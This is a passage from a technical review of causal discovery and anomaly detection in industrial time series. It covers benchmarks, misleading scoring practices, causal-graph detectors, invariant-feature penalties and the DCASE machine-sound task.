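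The kind of error also matters. PC ignores time order, and 55% of its wrong choices were variables that respond to the target. A detector that used these as parents would model the target from its own effects, which can cause false alarms when the regime changes. Most of Granger's wrong first choices were one step upstream of a true cause. A detector that used one of these would still rely on a stable relation, but it could attribute a fault between that variable and the target to the wrong variable.

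Some difficulties did little harm on their own. When each direct cause acted in only one of two unrecorded product grades, PCMCI+ still ranked a true cause first on all ten plants, although the share of correct entries in its lists fell from 79% to 63%. Sensor error did more harm, reducing that share to 47% when it made up half of each reading's variance. With 25 batches instead of 200, PCMCI+ ranked a true cause first on only seven of the ten plants.

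The benchmark also contains a controller, which made little difference to PCMCI+, DoubleML and SpaceTime. However, the benchmark leaves both the valve and the disturbance out of the list of candidates, so it doesn't test the pump problem of discovering that the load acts on the flow.

The test is also easier than a detector's task because the methods only have to find the causes of one target, whereas a detector needs the parents of every variable it scores. In addition, hidden variables in the simulation affect the target only through its recorded causes. In a real plant, an unmeasured impurity may affect quality directly, and then conditioning on the recorded causes cannot distinguish them from the other variables that the impurity affects.

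However, the benchmark simulates only Gaussian noise, which puts VARLiNGAM at a disadvantage. It also does not calculate how well an ideal method could do, so when every method fails, the signal may be too weak to recover.

### Records from real equipment

Data from real equipment avoid the artefacts of simulation, but somebody has to decide what the true causal graph is. In *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system*, Mogensen, Rathsman and Nilsson (2023) published data from a cooling plant at the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Lund, Sweden. The plant cools helium to 4.5 kelvin for a particle accelerator. The data contain 233 time series of temperatures, pressures, flows and other readings, typically sampled 14 times a second. They cover three periods of two to four days, and the setpoints changed only between periods.

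Engineers who know the plant drew its causal graph, which links subsystems such as turbines and compressors rather than individual sensors. Mogensen and colleagues warn that, for a system this complex, other graphs "may be equally correct in some sense", and they advise against reading much into small differences between methods. The helium circulates, so the graph contains a large loop, which many discovery algorithms do not allow. Mogensen and colleagues ran only simple correlation and Granger tests, and the Granger tests recovered some of the engineers' graph.

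The causRCA dataset contains 170 recordings of a lathe in normal operation and 100 of simulated faults, along with an expert graph of the machine. Mehling, Pieper and colleagues describe it in *Enabling Joint Benchmarking of Automated Root Cause Analysis and Causal Discovery*. They built it because researchers lacked realistic data for testing causal discovery and fault diagnosis together. *PRIM* (2026) reports scores for CausTR, which uses a causal graph to trace a fault to its source. The score measures how high the true source ranks among the top three suspects, with a maximum of 1.

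| Part of the lathe | Expert graph | Graph learned by PC |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Hydraulics | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Probe | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Using the learned graph lowered the score by about a quarter, even though each test used only the variables of one subsystem. With the whole machine's variables, the expert graph scored 0.77, and there is no result for a learned graph. The comparison also covers only one discovery algorithm, PC, which was among the weakest in the batch-plant benchmark.

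CIPCaD-Bench combines simulated data from the Tennessee Eastman process with real data from a food-processing line. The batch-plant benchmark uses both datasets to check its realism. The check looks for false candidate causes whose past is more informative about the target than that of a typical true cause. CIPCaD-Bench contains a larger share of these than most of the synthetic configurations, so the synthetic plants are not unusually hard on this measure. However, none of the eight methods was run on the CIPCaD-Bench data.

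### How changes of regime can help

Regime changes cause false links when an algorithm ignores them, but they can also reveal the direction of a causal arrow. In the version of the pump where the flow noise has a standard deviation of 10, Gaussian data from a single regime are equally consistent with load acting on flow and flow acting on load. When the setpoint moves from 50 to 65, the average flow at a given load stays the same but the average load at a given flow changes, so the arrow runs from load to flow.

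CD-NOD, a method by Huang and colleagues, adds the regime label or the time as an extra variable and applies this rule with tests that do not assume a linear relation. If the distribution of the load and the mechanism of the flow both change between regimes, CD-NOD compares the two sets of changes. They should be unrelated in the true causal direction, whereas in the wrong direction each factor of the joint distribution mixes both changes, so the factors tend to vary together. The comparison needs many regimes or a gradual drift, because two or three regimes are too few to show whether the changes are related.

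Plants can easily violate the assumption that mechanisms change independently. For example, a new recipe may raise the load and thicken the liquid at the same time, so the changes look related in both directions. CD-NOD then infers that the two variables share a hidden influence and leaves the causal direction between them undecided. It can handle a hidden common cause that is fixed within each regime or varies smoothly over time, such as the season, but an impurity that differs from one delivery to the next fits neither case.

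SpaceTime does not need regime labels. It alternates between three tasks until the result stops changing:

1. It fits curves to one stretch of the record and looks for the point where their prediction errors change.
2. It groups the stretches in which each variable depends on its parents in the same way.
3. It searches for the graph that gives the shortest description of the data within these groups.

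In simulations with five variables, 200 time points and three regimes, SpaceTime found the change points almost as well as when it was given the true graph. On daily records from 307 European river catchments, it found that rain raises a river's discharge the next day. At two German forest sites, it separated out unusual years such as 2003, a drought year in Europe. These results are sensible, but Mameche and colleagues did not test SpaceTime on an industrial plant. The batch-plant benchmark did not test SpaceTime's search for change points either, because the benchmark treated each batch as a single regime.

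SpaceTime also assumes that arrows never reverse and that each variable keeps the same parents, so only the strength or shape of an effect may change. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) criticizes this as a strong assumption. The pump's controller violates it, because the flow acts on the load through the controller under automatic control, and this link disappears under manual control. Manual operation still helps in learning the graph. If the operators move the load themselves, it no longer follows the back pressure, and its effect on the flow becomes visible.

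### Stable relations that are not causal

CGSTAE keeps relations that stay the same while the data distribution changes, on the assumption that they are probably causal. This is unsafe because a shared cause can also produce a stable correlation, as in the impurity example. Suppose the impurity has a standard deviation of 1, and the reactor temperature and the filter's pressure drop each equal the impurity plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their correlation is then 0.8, and it stays there in every regime where the impurity's influence on each is unchanged.

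Now the operators add steam, which raises the average temperature by 3 units and has no effect on the filter. The correlation within the new regime is still 0.8, so a method that compares correlations between regimes classifies the link as stable. But if a check predicts the pressure drop from the temperature, the predicted pressure drop rises by 2.4 units, and a 99% limit flags about 84% of normal samples.

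CD-NOD would rule out an arrow from temperature to pressure drop, because the pressure drop did not respond to the extra steam. It could still draw a false arrow in the other direction. Huang and colleagues show that when a hidden cause with a fixed distribution affects two variables and only one of their mechanisms changes, the data can distinguish between the two possible directions of an arrow. But a graph with no arrow gives the same pattern as an arrow from pressure drop to temperature. If both mechanisms change, the data cannot distinguish even the two directions.

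A causal relation can also be unstable. In the batch plants where each cause acts in only one product grade, a method that kept only stable links would tend to discard the true causes.

An experiment can settle what the records leave open. As Mogensen and colleagues point out, operators of engineered systems can change the inputs deliberately. If they raise the steam alone and the pressure drop doesn't respond, the temperature does not affect the filter within that range. To rule out an effect in the other direction, they would have to change the pressure drop, for example by cleaning the filter, and see whether the temperature moves.

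## Does causal structure improve detection when it is tested?

A plant's records rarely yield a fully correct causal graph, so a detector usually has to work with an imperfect one. Published tests give conflicting results on how much such a graph helps. On the Tennessee Eastman simulator, CGSTAE detected more faults than the methods it was compared with but also raised the most false alarms. Some common metrics are so lenient that even a detector that has learned nothing can score well on them.

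### How scoring can mislead

According to *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), researchers measured progress for most of the deep-learning era with point adjustment, which counts every sample in a fault as detected if the detector flags any one of them.

Suppose a record of 10,000 samples contains five faults of 100 samples each. A detector that flags 2% of samples at random hits about 10 of the 500 faulty samples and raises about 190 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.03. But it has an 87% chance of hitting each fault at least once, so with point adjustment it gets credit for about 434 faulty samples, and F1 rises to about 0.77. Longer faults raise the adjusted score further. If all 500 faulty samples belonged to one fault, flagging 1% of samples at random would give a point-adjusted F1 of about 0.91.

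Many papers also use the control limit that gives the best F1 on the labelled test data, which *LEAP* (2026) calls the oracle threshold. A plant has no such labels, and the practice hides the false alarms that a change of regime causes. In the earlier example where a new regime added 3 to every score, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.27 at the old limit. Choosing the best limit for each dataset would have given an F1 of 0.94 both before and after the change.

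AUROC needs no limit, but it counts an alarm two samples before a labelled fault as simply false, and engineers often can't date the start of a fault that precisely. VUS-ROC, the volume under the ROC surface, tolerates small timing errors. It places a buffer around each labelled fault, and an alarm inside the buffer earns partial credit that shrinks with distance from the fault. VUS-ROC is the average AUROC over all buffer widths w from 0 to a maximum W:

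VUS-ROC = (1/W) ∫₀ᵂ AUROC(w) dw

VUS-PR does the same with the area under the precision-recall curve. Neither measure shows how many false alarms a detector would raise at a limit an engineer set before the regime changed.

The TSB-AD benchmark (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) addressed several of these problems. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes it as 1,070 curated series from 40 collections, with fixed lists of files for tuning and for final scoring. *PaAno+* (2026) notes that TSB-AD leaves out point adjustment and splits each series at a fixed boundary, with only normal data before it. Any regime change after the boundary would therefore be there by chance. In TSB-AD's comparison of scoring methods, VUS-PR agreed best with human judgement. A later benchmark, TAB, compares 44 detection approaches, according to *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026).

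Researchers can still inflate VUS-ROC by training a detector many times and reporting the best run, because the AUROC of a random score varies around 0.5 from run to run. The AUPRC of a random score stays close to the share of faulty samples, so reporting the best run raises it little. *Did We Actually Fix It?* found 131 series on which reporting the best run inflated VUS-ROC but not VUS-PR, and none on which it inflated VUS-PR but not VUS-ROC.

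### One detector, with graph, anomaly and scoring varied

*When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of causal structure. This is a different group from the one that studied the coal mill. They used the same autoencoder with a causal part throughout and varied the quality of its graph, the type of anomaly and the scoring.

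The detector works in four steps:

1. It estimates a causal graph from the training data with Granger tests, using the last five samples of every variable.
2. The autoencoder reconstructs each window of readings, which gives a reconstruction score.
3. For each variable with parents, a linear equation predicts its value from the parents' recent values. The largest prediction error gives a structural score, which works much like the check on F − 2L.
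4. The final score is 70% reconstruction score and 30% structural score, after dividing each by its 99th percentile in training.

The first tests used two simulated systems with known causal graphs: a chain of five variables and a network of 20. Some anomalies were spikes visible in a single variable's readings. Others changed only the relation between a variable and its parents, leaving each variable's own distribution unchanged.

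On the chain, the autoencoder without a graph had an F1 of 0.800, and the full detector had an F1 of 0.976. Removing the causal part from the full detector lowered F1 to 0.781, so nearly all of the gain came from that part. On the 20-variable system, F1 rose from 0.775 to 0.993.

The advantage of the causal part depended on how badly the anomaly broke the relation. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, there was no advantage below about 0.3, and the advantage stopped growing at about 0.4 to 0.5. This agrees with the theory, since a detector that checks relations should do better only when a relation breaks.

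### How much of the gain needs the right graph

Zhang and colleagues then replaced true links with false ones. Replacing every true link reduced the gain on the 20-variable system from 0.216 to 0.133, about 61% of its original size. A random graph with the same number of links scored 0.863, well above the 0.775 of the autoencoder without a graph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the number of links, because the structural score works as long as there are some parents to predict from.

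The chain supports that conclusion less. There the gain fell from 0.168 to 0.025, so only about 15% remained. One possible reason is that in a network of 20 connected variables, a wrong parent often shares causes with the right one and still predicts fairly well.

This experiment also makes wrong parents look useful, because the regime is the same in training and testing. Suppose a detector wrongly treats the ambient temperature A as the parent of the pump's flow F. During the training weeks, when high loads coincide with warm weather, the best prediction is F = 100 + 4(A − 20), with 99% limits of about ±11.8. If a leak reduces the flow by 20 units, this check flags 96% of the leaking samples. When the plant moves its high-load operation to the night, with a load of about 60 and a temperature of about 15, the same check flags more than 99% of normal samples.

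The graphs were also unusually easy to estimate. The Granger tests recovered the chain exactly in four of five runs and almost every link of the larger system. But they used a maximum lag of five samples, which was the longest true delay in the simulation, and engineers usually don't know the longest delay in a plant. With a maximum lag of three, the F1 for finding the right links in the larger system fell from 0.997 to 0.487.

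### Real telemetry

The real data came from two NASA spacecraft telemetry collections, MSL and SMAP, and the eBay server dataset PSM. The table shows results on the 27 MSL series with labelled anomalies. Spectral residual is a simple method based on a signal's frequency spectrum, and the random score is a control that does not depend on the data.

| Method | Point-adjusted F1 | Plain F1 | AUROC | VUS-ROC |
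|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | 0.874 | 0.199 | 0.502 | not given |
| Spectral residual | 0.914 | 0.245 | 0.577 | 0.558 |
| PCA | 0.907 | 0.385 | 0.628 | 0.585 |
| Autoencoder without a graph | 0.868 | 0.357 | 0.703 | 0.679 |
| Full detector with the causal part | 0.857 | 0.351 | 0.678 | 0.652 |

With point adjustment and a threshold chosen using the test labels, the random score beat the full detector on MSL, SMAP (0.842 against 0.799) and PSM (0.981 against 0.929), although the differences on MSL and SMAP could be due to chance. On MSL, VUS-ROC separated both autoencoders from the simpler methods, and the causal part lowered VUS-ROC on 23 of the 27 series.

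Across the 81 MSL and SMAP series, the causal part's gain in point-adjusted F1 was almost uncorrelated with its gain in VUS-ROC (correlation 0.02). A paper that reports only point-adjusted F1 therefore gives almost no information about whether its causal part improves VUS-ROC.

Zhang and colleagues trace the loss on MSL to sparse graphs. The median graph contained only 0.6% of the possible links, so few variables had parents to predict from. But the structural score carried some information. When they combined it with PCA instead of the autoencoder, VUS-ROC rose from 0.578 to 0.640 on MSL and from 0.592 to 0.604 on SMAP. These figures, from a single run, suggest that the loss on MSL came at least partly from how the detector combined its two scores.

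### A rule for when to use the causal part

Zhang and colleagues propose two checks that need only the training data. The first is density, the share of possible links that the estimated graph contains, which should be at least 0.056. The second is reproducibility, how often the average link reappears when the engineer re-estimates the graph on ten subsamples, each half the length of the record. They suggest a minimum of about 0.6. They also advise using known or injected faults to confirm that faults in the system break relations.

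The table shows the average change in VUS-ROC over 76 MSL and SMAP series, compared with leaving the causal part off everywhere.

| Rule | Series with the causal part on | Average change over all 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 76 | −0.0118 |
| Density of at least 0.056 | 38 | +0.0085 |
| The same density, and reproducibility of at least 0.50 | 29 | +0.0088 |
| The same density, and reproducibility of at least 0.589 | 22 | +0.0070 |
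| On only where it helped, known in hindsight | 28 | +0.0165 |

The rule avoids the loss of about 0.012 from using the causal part everywhere, but the gains are small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the density check may only be separating SMAP from MSL, because 38 of 50 SMAP series pass it and no MSL series does.

Graph reproducibility adds almost nothing to the average over all 76 series. Within SMAP, however, the causal part raised VUS-ROC by 0.022 on average in the half with more reproducible graphs and lowered it by 0.029 in the other half. Even in the more reproducible half, it helped on only 14 of 25 series.

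The estimated graph for PSM contains 486 of the 600 possible links, and the average link reappeared in 79% of subsamples. This graph would pass both checks, yet adding the causal part raised VUS-ROC only from 0.749 to 0.753.

A coincidental link can also pass the reproducibility check. The pump's load and the weather moved together throughout the training weeks, so any half of that record would show the same link. Estimating the graph separately in each operating regime would be a harder test and more relevant to a plant that changes regime.

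Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study. All the results on real data come from one family of autoencoders and one way of estimating the graph, and the data come from spacecraft and servers, not process plants. They did not rerun the better-known neural detectors or measure false alarms in a new regime at an alarm limit fixed beforehand.

### Detectors with the wrong links

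Heppel and colleagues had already tested deliberately wrong graphs in 2024, on their simulated system of six variables. They gave their detector, in its neural or kernel version, five different graphs: the true graph, the true links plus a few false ones, every possible link between successive samples, every such link except the true ones, and no links.

The table shows average precision, where guessing scores about 0.10. In the last column, the error starts in one variable and spreads to the variables it affects.

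| Graph | Estimator | Sensor-like error | Error in a driven variable | Error that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Neural | 0.621 | 0.464 | 0.245 |
| True plus a few false links | Neural | 0.633 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
| All possible links | Neural | 0.273 | 0.163 | 0.190 |
| True | Kernel | 0.470 | 0.429 | 0.124 |
| Only false links | Kernel | 0.604 | 0.104 | 0.110 |
| None | Kernel | 0.514 | 0.226 | 0.156 |

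For the driven variable, a detector whose graph had only false links did as badly as guessing and worse than one with no graph. This is closer to Zhang and colleagues' result on their chain than to their result on the 20-variable system. Adding a few extra links did much less harm than losing the true ones, which suggests that an engineer unsure about a link should usually keep it. This advice has a limit, because the detector with every possible link did badly on all three kinds of error.

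For the sensor-like errors, which hit a variable with no causes among the other sensors, the completely wrong graph beat the true one.

Heppel and colleagues also tested their detector on C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines running until they fail, but there they used only a graph estimated from the data. They chose the subset with six operating conditions and counted each engine's early flights as normal and its last 20 or so as anomalous.

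The causal detector had an average precision of 0.691 with neural estimates alone and 0.711 with kernel estimates alone. A neural network that modelled all the variables together, without a graph, scored 0.911. Heppel and colleagues then combined the two estimators, using kernels for variables with few parents and networks for the rest, and reached 0.924. At a 5% false alarm rate, the combination detected 95.8% of anomalous samples, compared with 87.6% for the network without a graph.

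This is one of the few comparisons at a stated false alarm rate, and the improvement is substantial. However, the choice of estimator mattered more than using a graph, and the paper appears to have introduced the combination only after the neural version gave unstable results. It also divided engines from one set between training and testing, so the training data would have covered the same six operating conditions, and the test does not show how well the method works in a new one.

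### Four causal detectors and their tests

Papers on causal detectors often justify using causal structure by its robustness to changing conditions. Four recent papers illustrate how far their experiments support this claim. GCAD, by Liu and colleagues, and CAAD, by Wang and colleagues, train a forecasting network and measure how strongly each variable's recent past influences the forecasts of the others. The anomaly score rises when the pattern of influence departs from normal.

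*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso, 2026) introduces CGT, which estimates a causal graph with PCMCI and forecasts each variable mainly from its parents in that graph. *Causal Graph Profiling via Structural Divergence for Robust Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CGAD, which learns one graph from normal data and another from attack data. CGAD then estimates a new graph for every 15 minutes of readings and raises an alarm if that graph is closer to the attack graph than to the normal one.

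In the table, SMD and ASD are server datasets and CATSv2 is synthetic.

| Detector | Data | Scoring | Regime deliberately kept out of training | False alarms reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCAD | SWaT, SMD, PSM, MSL, SMAP | AUROC, AUPRC | No | No |
| CAAD | SWaT, SMD, PSM, CATSv2 | F1 without point adjustment, limits from training data, AUROC, AUPRC | No | Only in plots of single cases |
| CGT | SWaT, SMD, ASD | F1 with a segment-level adjustment, a limit that updates as data arrive, AUROC | No | Only through precision |
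| CGAD | SWaT, WADI, Tennessee Eastman, SMD | Point-adjusted F1, AUROC, AUPRC | No | No |

CGAD is hard to compare with the others because it trains on labelled attacks, which most plants don't have. Malarkkan and colleagues describe it as resilient to distribution shift, but their robustness test used subsets of the SWaT and WADI data, and they attribute its stable scores to the subsets coming from the same underlying distribution. On the Tennessee Eastman simulator, CGAD had a higher point-adjusted F1 than a one-class support vector machine (0.830 against 0.813) but a lower AUPRC (0.789 against 0.844).

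Removing the causal part of GCAD lowered AUROC from 0.869 to 0.848 on SWaT and from 0.953 to 0.941 on SMD. On SMAP, which Liu and colleagues say has severe distribution shift, GCAD had the best AUROC, but a method that models the density of the data had a higher AUPRC, 0.526 against 0.456. They attribute that method's result to its ability to handle shift.

CAAD reached an F1 of 0.952 on SWaT with a threshold taken from the training data, while the best rival reached 0.324. SWaT's normal readings differ between training and test, so the gap could reflect robustness to that shift, but it could also come from differences in setup. Wang and colleagues took the rivals' scores from another paper, while CAAD used 30 selected sensors out of 51 and left out actuators that hardly varied, which may have removed some of the channels that shift.

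CAAD's score based on causal links also contributed very little. F1 on SWaT was 0.952 without it and only 0.962 when it was given full weight. On the other three datasets, F1 changed by less than 0.001. Modelling the readings at two time scales helped more, raising F1 on SWaT from 0.784 to 0.952. But even with a single time scale, CAAD was far ahead of the best competing method, so neither part explains most of its lead.

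Wang and colleagues report one case in which the causal score seemed to prevent false alarms. On Exathlon, a cloud-computing dataset, it raised precision nearly fourfold, to 0.68, with about the same detection rate. However, the detector only adds the causal score to the forecast error, so the causal score cannot lower any sample's total score. AUROC and AUPRC also stayed about the same. The gain in precision therefore more likely came from a better-placed alarm limit than from a better ranking of normal and anomalous samples.

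In CGT's tests, the number of links affected detection. F1 on SWaT fell from 0.839 to 0.801 when Khosravinia and colleagues randomly removed a quarter of the estimated links, to 0.770 when they removed half, and to 0.656 when they allowed every link. They did not try a random graph with the same number of links, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from having the right links and how much from a smaller network input.

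CGT can also use readings from variables that are not parents, if a check finds that its score does not depend on them too heavily. Adding these readings raised F1 on SMD from 0.949 to 0.953. The test included no deliberate change of regime, so correlations with these variables were unlikely to do harm.

### An experiment that would test the claim

To test whether causal structure prevents false alarms, an experiment has to measure them in a regime that the detector has never met. The Tennessee Eastman simulator suits this because public simulations already cover six regimes, and its equations provide a reference for the true graph. The experiment would have these steps:

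1. Train on normal data from five regimes and keep the sixth out entirely. Add a channel, such as a simulated ambient temperature, that follows the production rate in the five training regimes but not in the sixth.
2. Build four versions of one detector that differ only in their graph: none, the true graph, a graph estimated from the training data, and a random graph with as many links as the true one.
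3. Set each control limit on separate normal data from the training regimes, for a 1% false alarm rate, and do not change it afterwards.
4. Run all four versions on normal data from the sixth regime and record their false alarm rates.
5. Add faults in the sixth regime and record the detection rates at the same limits. The faults should include broken mechanisms, such as leaks, as well as faulty sensors and control faults that leave the mechanisms intact.
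6. Repeat the experiment with each regime left out in turn and with several random seeds, and report every run.

If the causal argument is right, the false alarm rate in the sixth regime should stay near 1% for the version with the true graph and rise well above that for the versions with no graph and a random graph. If the random graph does as well as the true one, the benefit comes from limiting which inputs the network can use. The version with an estimated graph shows how much of the benefit a plant could expect without a perfect graph. The comparison also needs detection rates, because a detector that ignores most of its inputs would also raise few false alarms.

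The experimenters would also have to decide whether to score variables that have no parents, such as the pump's load. Running the experiment both ways would show how many false alarms scoring them adds and how many control faults it catches. Successive samples within a run resemble each other, so each simulated run should count as one observation when comparing false alarm rates.

A further run should deliberately change a mechanism, for example by altering a reaction rate within the permitted range. The causal detector should raise false alarms in that run, because the relation it checks has changed. If it doesn't, its low false alarm rate in the sixth regime may only be due to insensitivity.

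The same design would work on a real plant with records from before and after a scheduled change of product grade. Engineers would need the production schedule to identify the new regime and maintenance records to confirm that the plant was healthy. Few real faults would occur in the new regime, so they could reliably estimate the false alarm rate much sooner than the detection rate.

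## Do invariant features make detectors robust to new regimes?

Invariant features are meant to avoid false alarms without requiring a causal graph. An invariant feature is a quantity computed from the readings that has the same distribution during normal operation in every environment. An environment is a labelled group of data, such as the data from one operating regime. If a detector scores only invariant features, its false alarm rate should not rise when the process moves between the labelled regimes.

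F − 2L is an invariant feature of the pump, and a training procedure could find it without knowing that load acts on flow. The average of F − bL, where b is an unknown weight, differs by 15(2 − b) between normal records from the setpoints 50 and 65. This difference is zero only when b is 2.

### Invariant but uninformative features

*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's features as invariant if their distribution stays the same under an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the environment. The features must also carry enough information to reveal an anomaly, because a constant feature would meet this definition but detect nothing.

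Their example has three measurements per object. Normal objects satisfy x₁ = x₂, with both between 0 and 1. The third measurement, x₃, identifies the environment and is 0 for all training objects. The table compares three encoders, functions that turn measurements into features.

| Features kept | Same distribution in every environment | Enough to detect x₁ ≠ x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Yes | No |
| x₁ and x₂ | Yes | Yes |
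| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | No | Yes |

If an encoder keeps only x₁, the normal object (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) both get the feature 1, so a detector can't tell them apart. If the encoder keeps all three coordinates, it also passes on x₃, which never varied in training, so a detector may flag every normal object from another environment.

For the pump, keeping both L and F means keeping everything, while F − 2L alone is invariant. F − 2L is informative enough to detect a leak, but not the control fault that drives the load to 70. Adding L − setpoint would detect that fault too.

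### The penalty

Carvalho and colleagues base their method for learning invariant features on a causal diagram. They divide each object into a part that determines whether it is anomalous and a part, called style, that the environment affects. Invariant features can depend only on the first part. If nothing links the environment to the occurrence of anomalies, that part is statistically independent of the environment, so the features must be too.

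Sometimes the environment and anomalies share a cause. Suppose a plant runs at high load in the months before each maintenance shutdown, when its equipment is most worn. A good feature will take abnormal values more often at high load because more faults occur then. Forcing its overall distribution to match between regimes would train the network to suppress signs of faults. In this case, the theorem requires the feature to be independent of the environment only among objects with the same status, normal or anomalous.

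Every invariant feature meets this condition, but a feature that meets it can still change in an environment outside the training data.

The training software measures departures from the condition with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. It uses a similarity function k, for example k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two regimes,

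MMD² = (average k within the first regime) + (average k within the second) − 2 × (average k between regimes)

When the pump's load is measured in training standard deviations, the two regimes are centred on 0 and 3. The average similarity is 0.58 within each regime and 0.13 between them, which gives an MMD² of 0.90. For F − 2L, all three average similarities are equal, so the MMD is zero. MMD compares whole distributions, so it is also above zero when two regimes have the same mean but different spreads.

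The training loss is then

loss = detector's usual loss + λ × (sum of the MMDs between all pairs of environments)

The usual loss favors features that describe the data well, the penalty favors features that look alike across environments, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. The software computes the MMD on normal data only, because the training record contains no anomalies. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that this meets half of the theorem's requirement when the environment and anomalies share a cause. They conjecture that this is enough if being anomalous does not affect an object's style.

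### Tests on images

Carvalho and colleagues added the penalty to six existing deep detectors and ran each experiment with five random seeds. All the data were images, so the results are not direct evidence about process records.

The experiment closest to a new operating regime uses Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from five hospitals that differ in staining, imaging and patients. The detectors were trained on normal tissue from two or three hospitals and tested on detecting tumours in images from the others. The penalty raised AUROC at the unfamiliar hospitals by 2% to 8%, and two of the six detectors nearly matched their performance at the training hospitals.

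The gains were larger, 5% to 15%, on photographs of birds, where water birds were normal and land birds were anomalies. The training set had 3,498 photographs of water birds against land and only 184 against water, and the robustness test used water backgrounds. Because the training data included some water backgrounds, the test resembles a plant running in a rarely used regime more than one entering a new regime. The penalty also raised AUROC on land backgrounds.

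In the third set of experiments, the researchers changed up to four properties, such as colour, position and size, in images of digits and clothes. Performance fell as they changed more properties, but it fell less with the penalty.

Performance first rose and then fell as λ increased. Too large a λ can make the network give every input nearly the same features, as a constant feature map does in theory. The suggested simple search for the best λ requires labelled anomalies, and most plants have few. All these results are AUROCs, which do not measure false alarms at a fixed limit.

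### How many regimes the training data need

The penalty can only remove differences that appear between the training environments. Suppose the pump's two regimes both come from weeks when high load coincided with warm weather, so that the ambient temperature is A = 0.4L + u, with zero-mean noise u. The feature A − 0.4L has the same distribution at both setpoints, so the penalty does not remove it. A detector using this feature would still raise false alarms once high-load operation moved to the night.

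Adding a record of heavy running at night would solve this. No weighted difference that includes the temperature has the same average in all three regimes, so only F − 2L remains. Each added regime can rule out one more unstable combination if its averages differ from the others in a new direction. The pump has two quantities that vary with the regime, load and weather, so ruling out its unstable combinations takes three regimes.

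The same count holds in theory for a related method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM uses labelled data to look for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. In practice, its training loss includes a penalty that grows if adjusting the classifier to one environment would reduce its error there.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed when invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeds. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and others have a relation that varies with the environment. If the observations are linear mixtures of these features and each environment provides unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, it relies on the varying features. A predictor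 that uses only the varying features can have a lower training error than the correct one. By this count, the six public regimes of the Tennessee Eastman simulator would protect against at most five varying features.

The result for nonlinear mixtures is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor satisfies the IRM objective almost perfectly and behaves like the correct one in training, but behaves like an ordinary classifier in any environment far enough from the training ones. If the varying features reverse their relation to the label there, its accuracy is almost zero. The proof does not show that training would find this predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the version of IRM used in practice can miss the intended invariances even on very simple problems, and can do worse than training without any penalty.

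These proofs concern classifiers trained with labels, so they do not apply directly to a penalty on normal data. But the pump example has the same weakness, and the MMD penalty has no guarantee for kinds of regime absent from the training data.

### When the penalty removes evidence of a fault

If a permitted change alters a mechanism, making the features invariant can remove the relation that would reveal a fault. Suppose the training data include the pump's usual liquid, for which flow F = 2L + e at load L, and the thicker one, for which F = 1.9L + e. If the load averages 50 for both, the average of F − bL differs between them by 5 units for every b, so the only invariant combination of load and flow is the load itself. A strong penalty would push the network to ignore the flow, and the detector could no longer find a leak.

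The choice of environments matters for the same reason. If an engineer labels each month as an environment, the penalty suppresses everything that differs between months, including seasonal effects and the gradual build-up of deposits in a heat exchanger, which the engineer may want to detect. Labels based on the production schedule would avoid some of this if the plant returns to each regime several times at different stages of wear. Carvalho and colleagues also warn that the penalty works less well when the environments are not clearly distinct. They cite work that estimates the environments and features together, but this requires enough extra information about the samples.

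A detector can instead use the regime and separate its effects from those of wear, as in *Anomaly Detection Method for Complex Systems* (Wang and Liu, 2025). In this model, a directed-graph encoder learns how operating conditions change the causal links and their strength. Another part learns the degradation features that the detector uses. For the pump, such a model could learn a slope of 2 for one product and 1.9 for the other, then check the flow against the appropriate slope.

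Wang and Liu tested their method on real monitoring data from the brake control system of a high-speed train, where operating conditions change continually. But separating the effects of operating conditions from those of degradation requires a record in which the two vary independently. If the train ran its most demanding route only late in the record, when the brakes were worn, we could not tell from the data alone whether the route or the wear had changed the readings.

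### The DCASE tests on machine sounds

The largest public test of anomaly detection on machines whose conditions change is a sound-based task in the DCASE Challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events). The task, which covers faulty machines, began in 2020 and added changes of condition in 2021. *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) calls it the de facto benchmark for the problem.

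*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the task. For each machine, entrants receive 990 clips of normal sound from an old condition and only ten from a new one. The conditions may differ in machine speed, load, background noise or microphone position. In the test, the detector must use the same threshold for both conditions without knowing which one a clip comes from. The machines in the final test are also different types from those used for development, so entrants cannot tune their detectors on known faults.

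The organizers supply a simple autoencoder for comparison. The table gives its AUROC on the development machines in percent, where 50 is chance. Each AUROC is computed from normal clips from one condition and faulty clips from both.

| Machine | Old condition | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car, recorded | 75.6 | 37.9 |
| Toy car, simulated acoustics | 69.6 | 61.2 |
| Fan | 61.5 | 46.9 |
| Gearbox | 68.2 | 49.8 |
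| Slide rail | 67.3 | 45.1 |
| Bearing | 62.3 | 59.6 |
| Valve | 67.7 | 68.8 |

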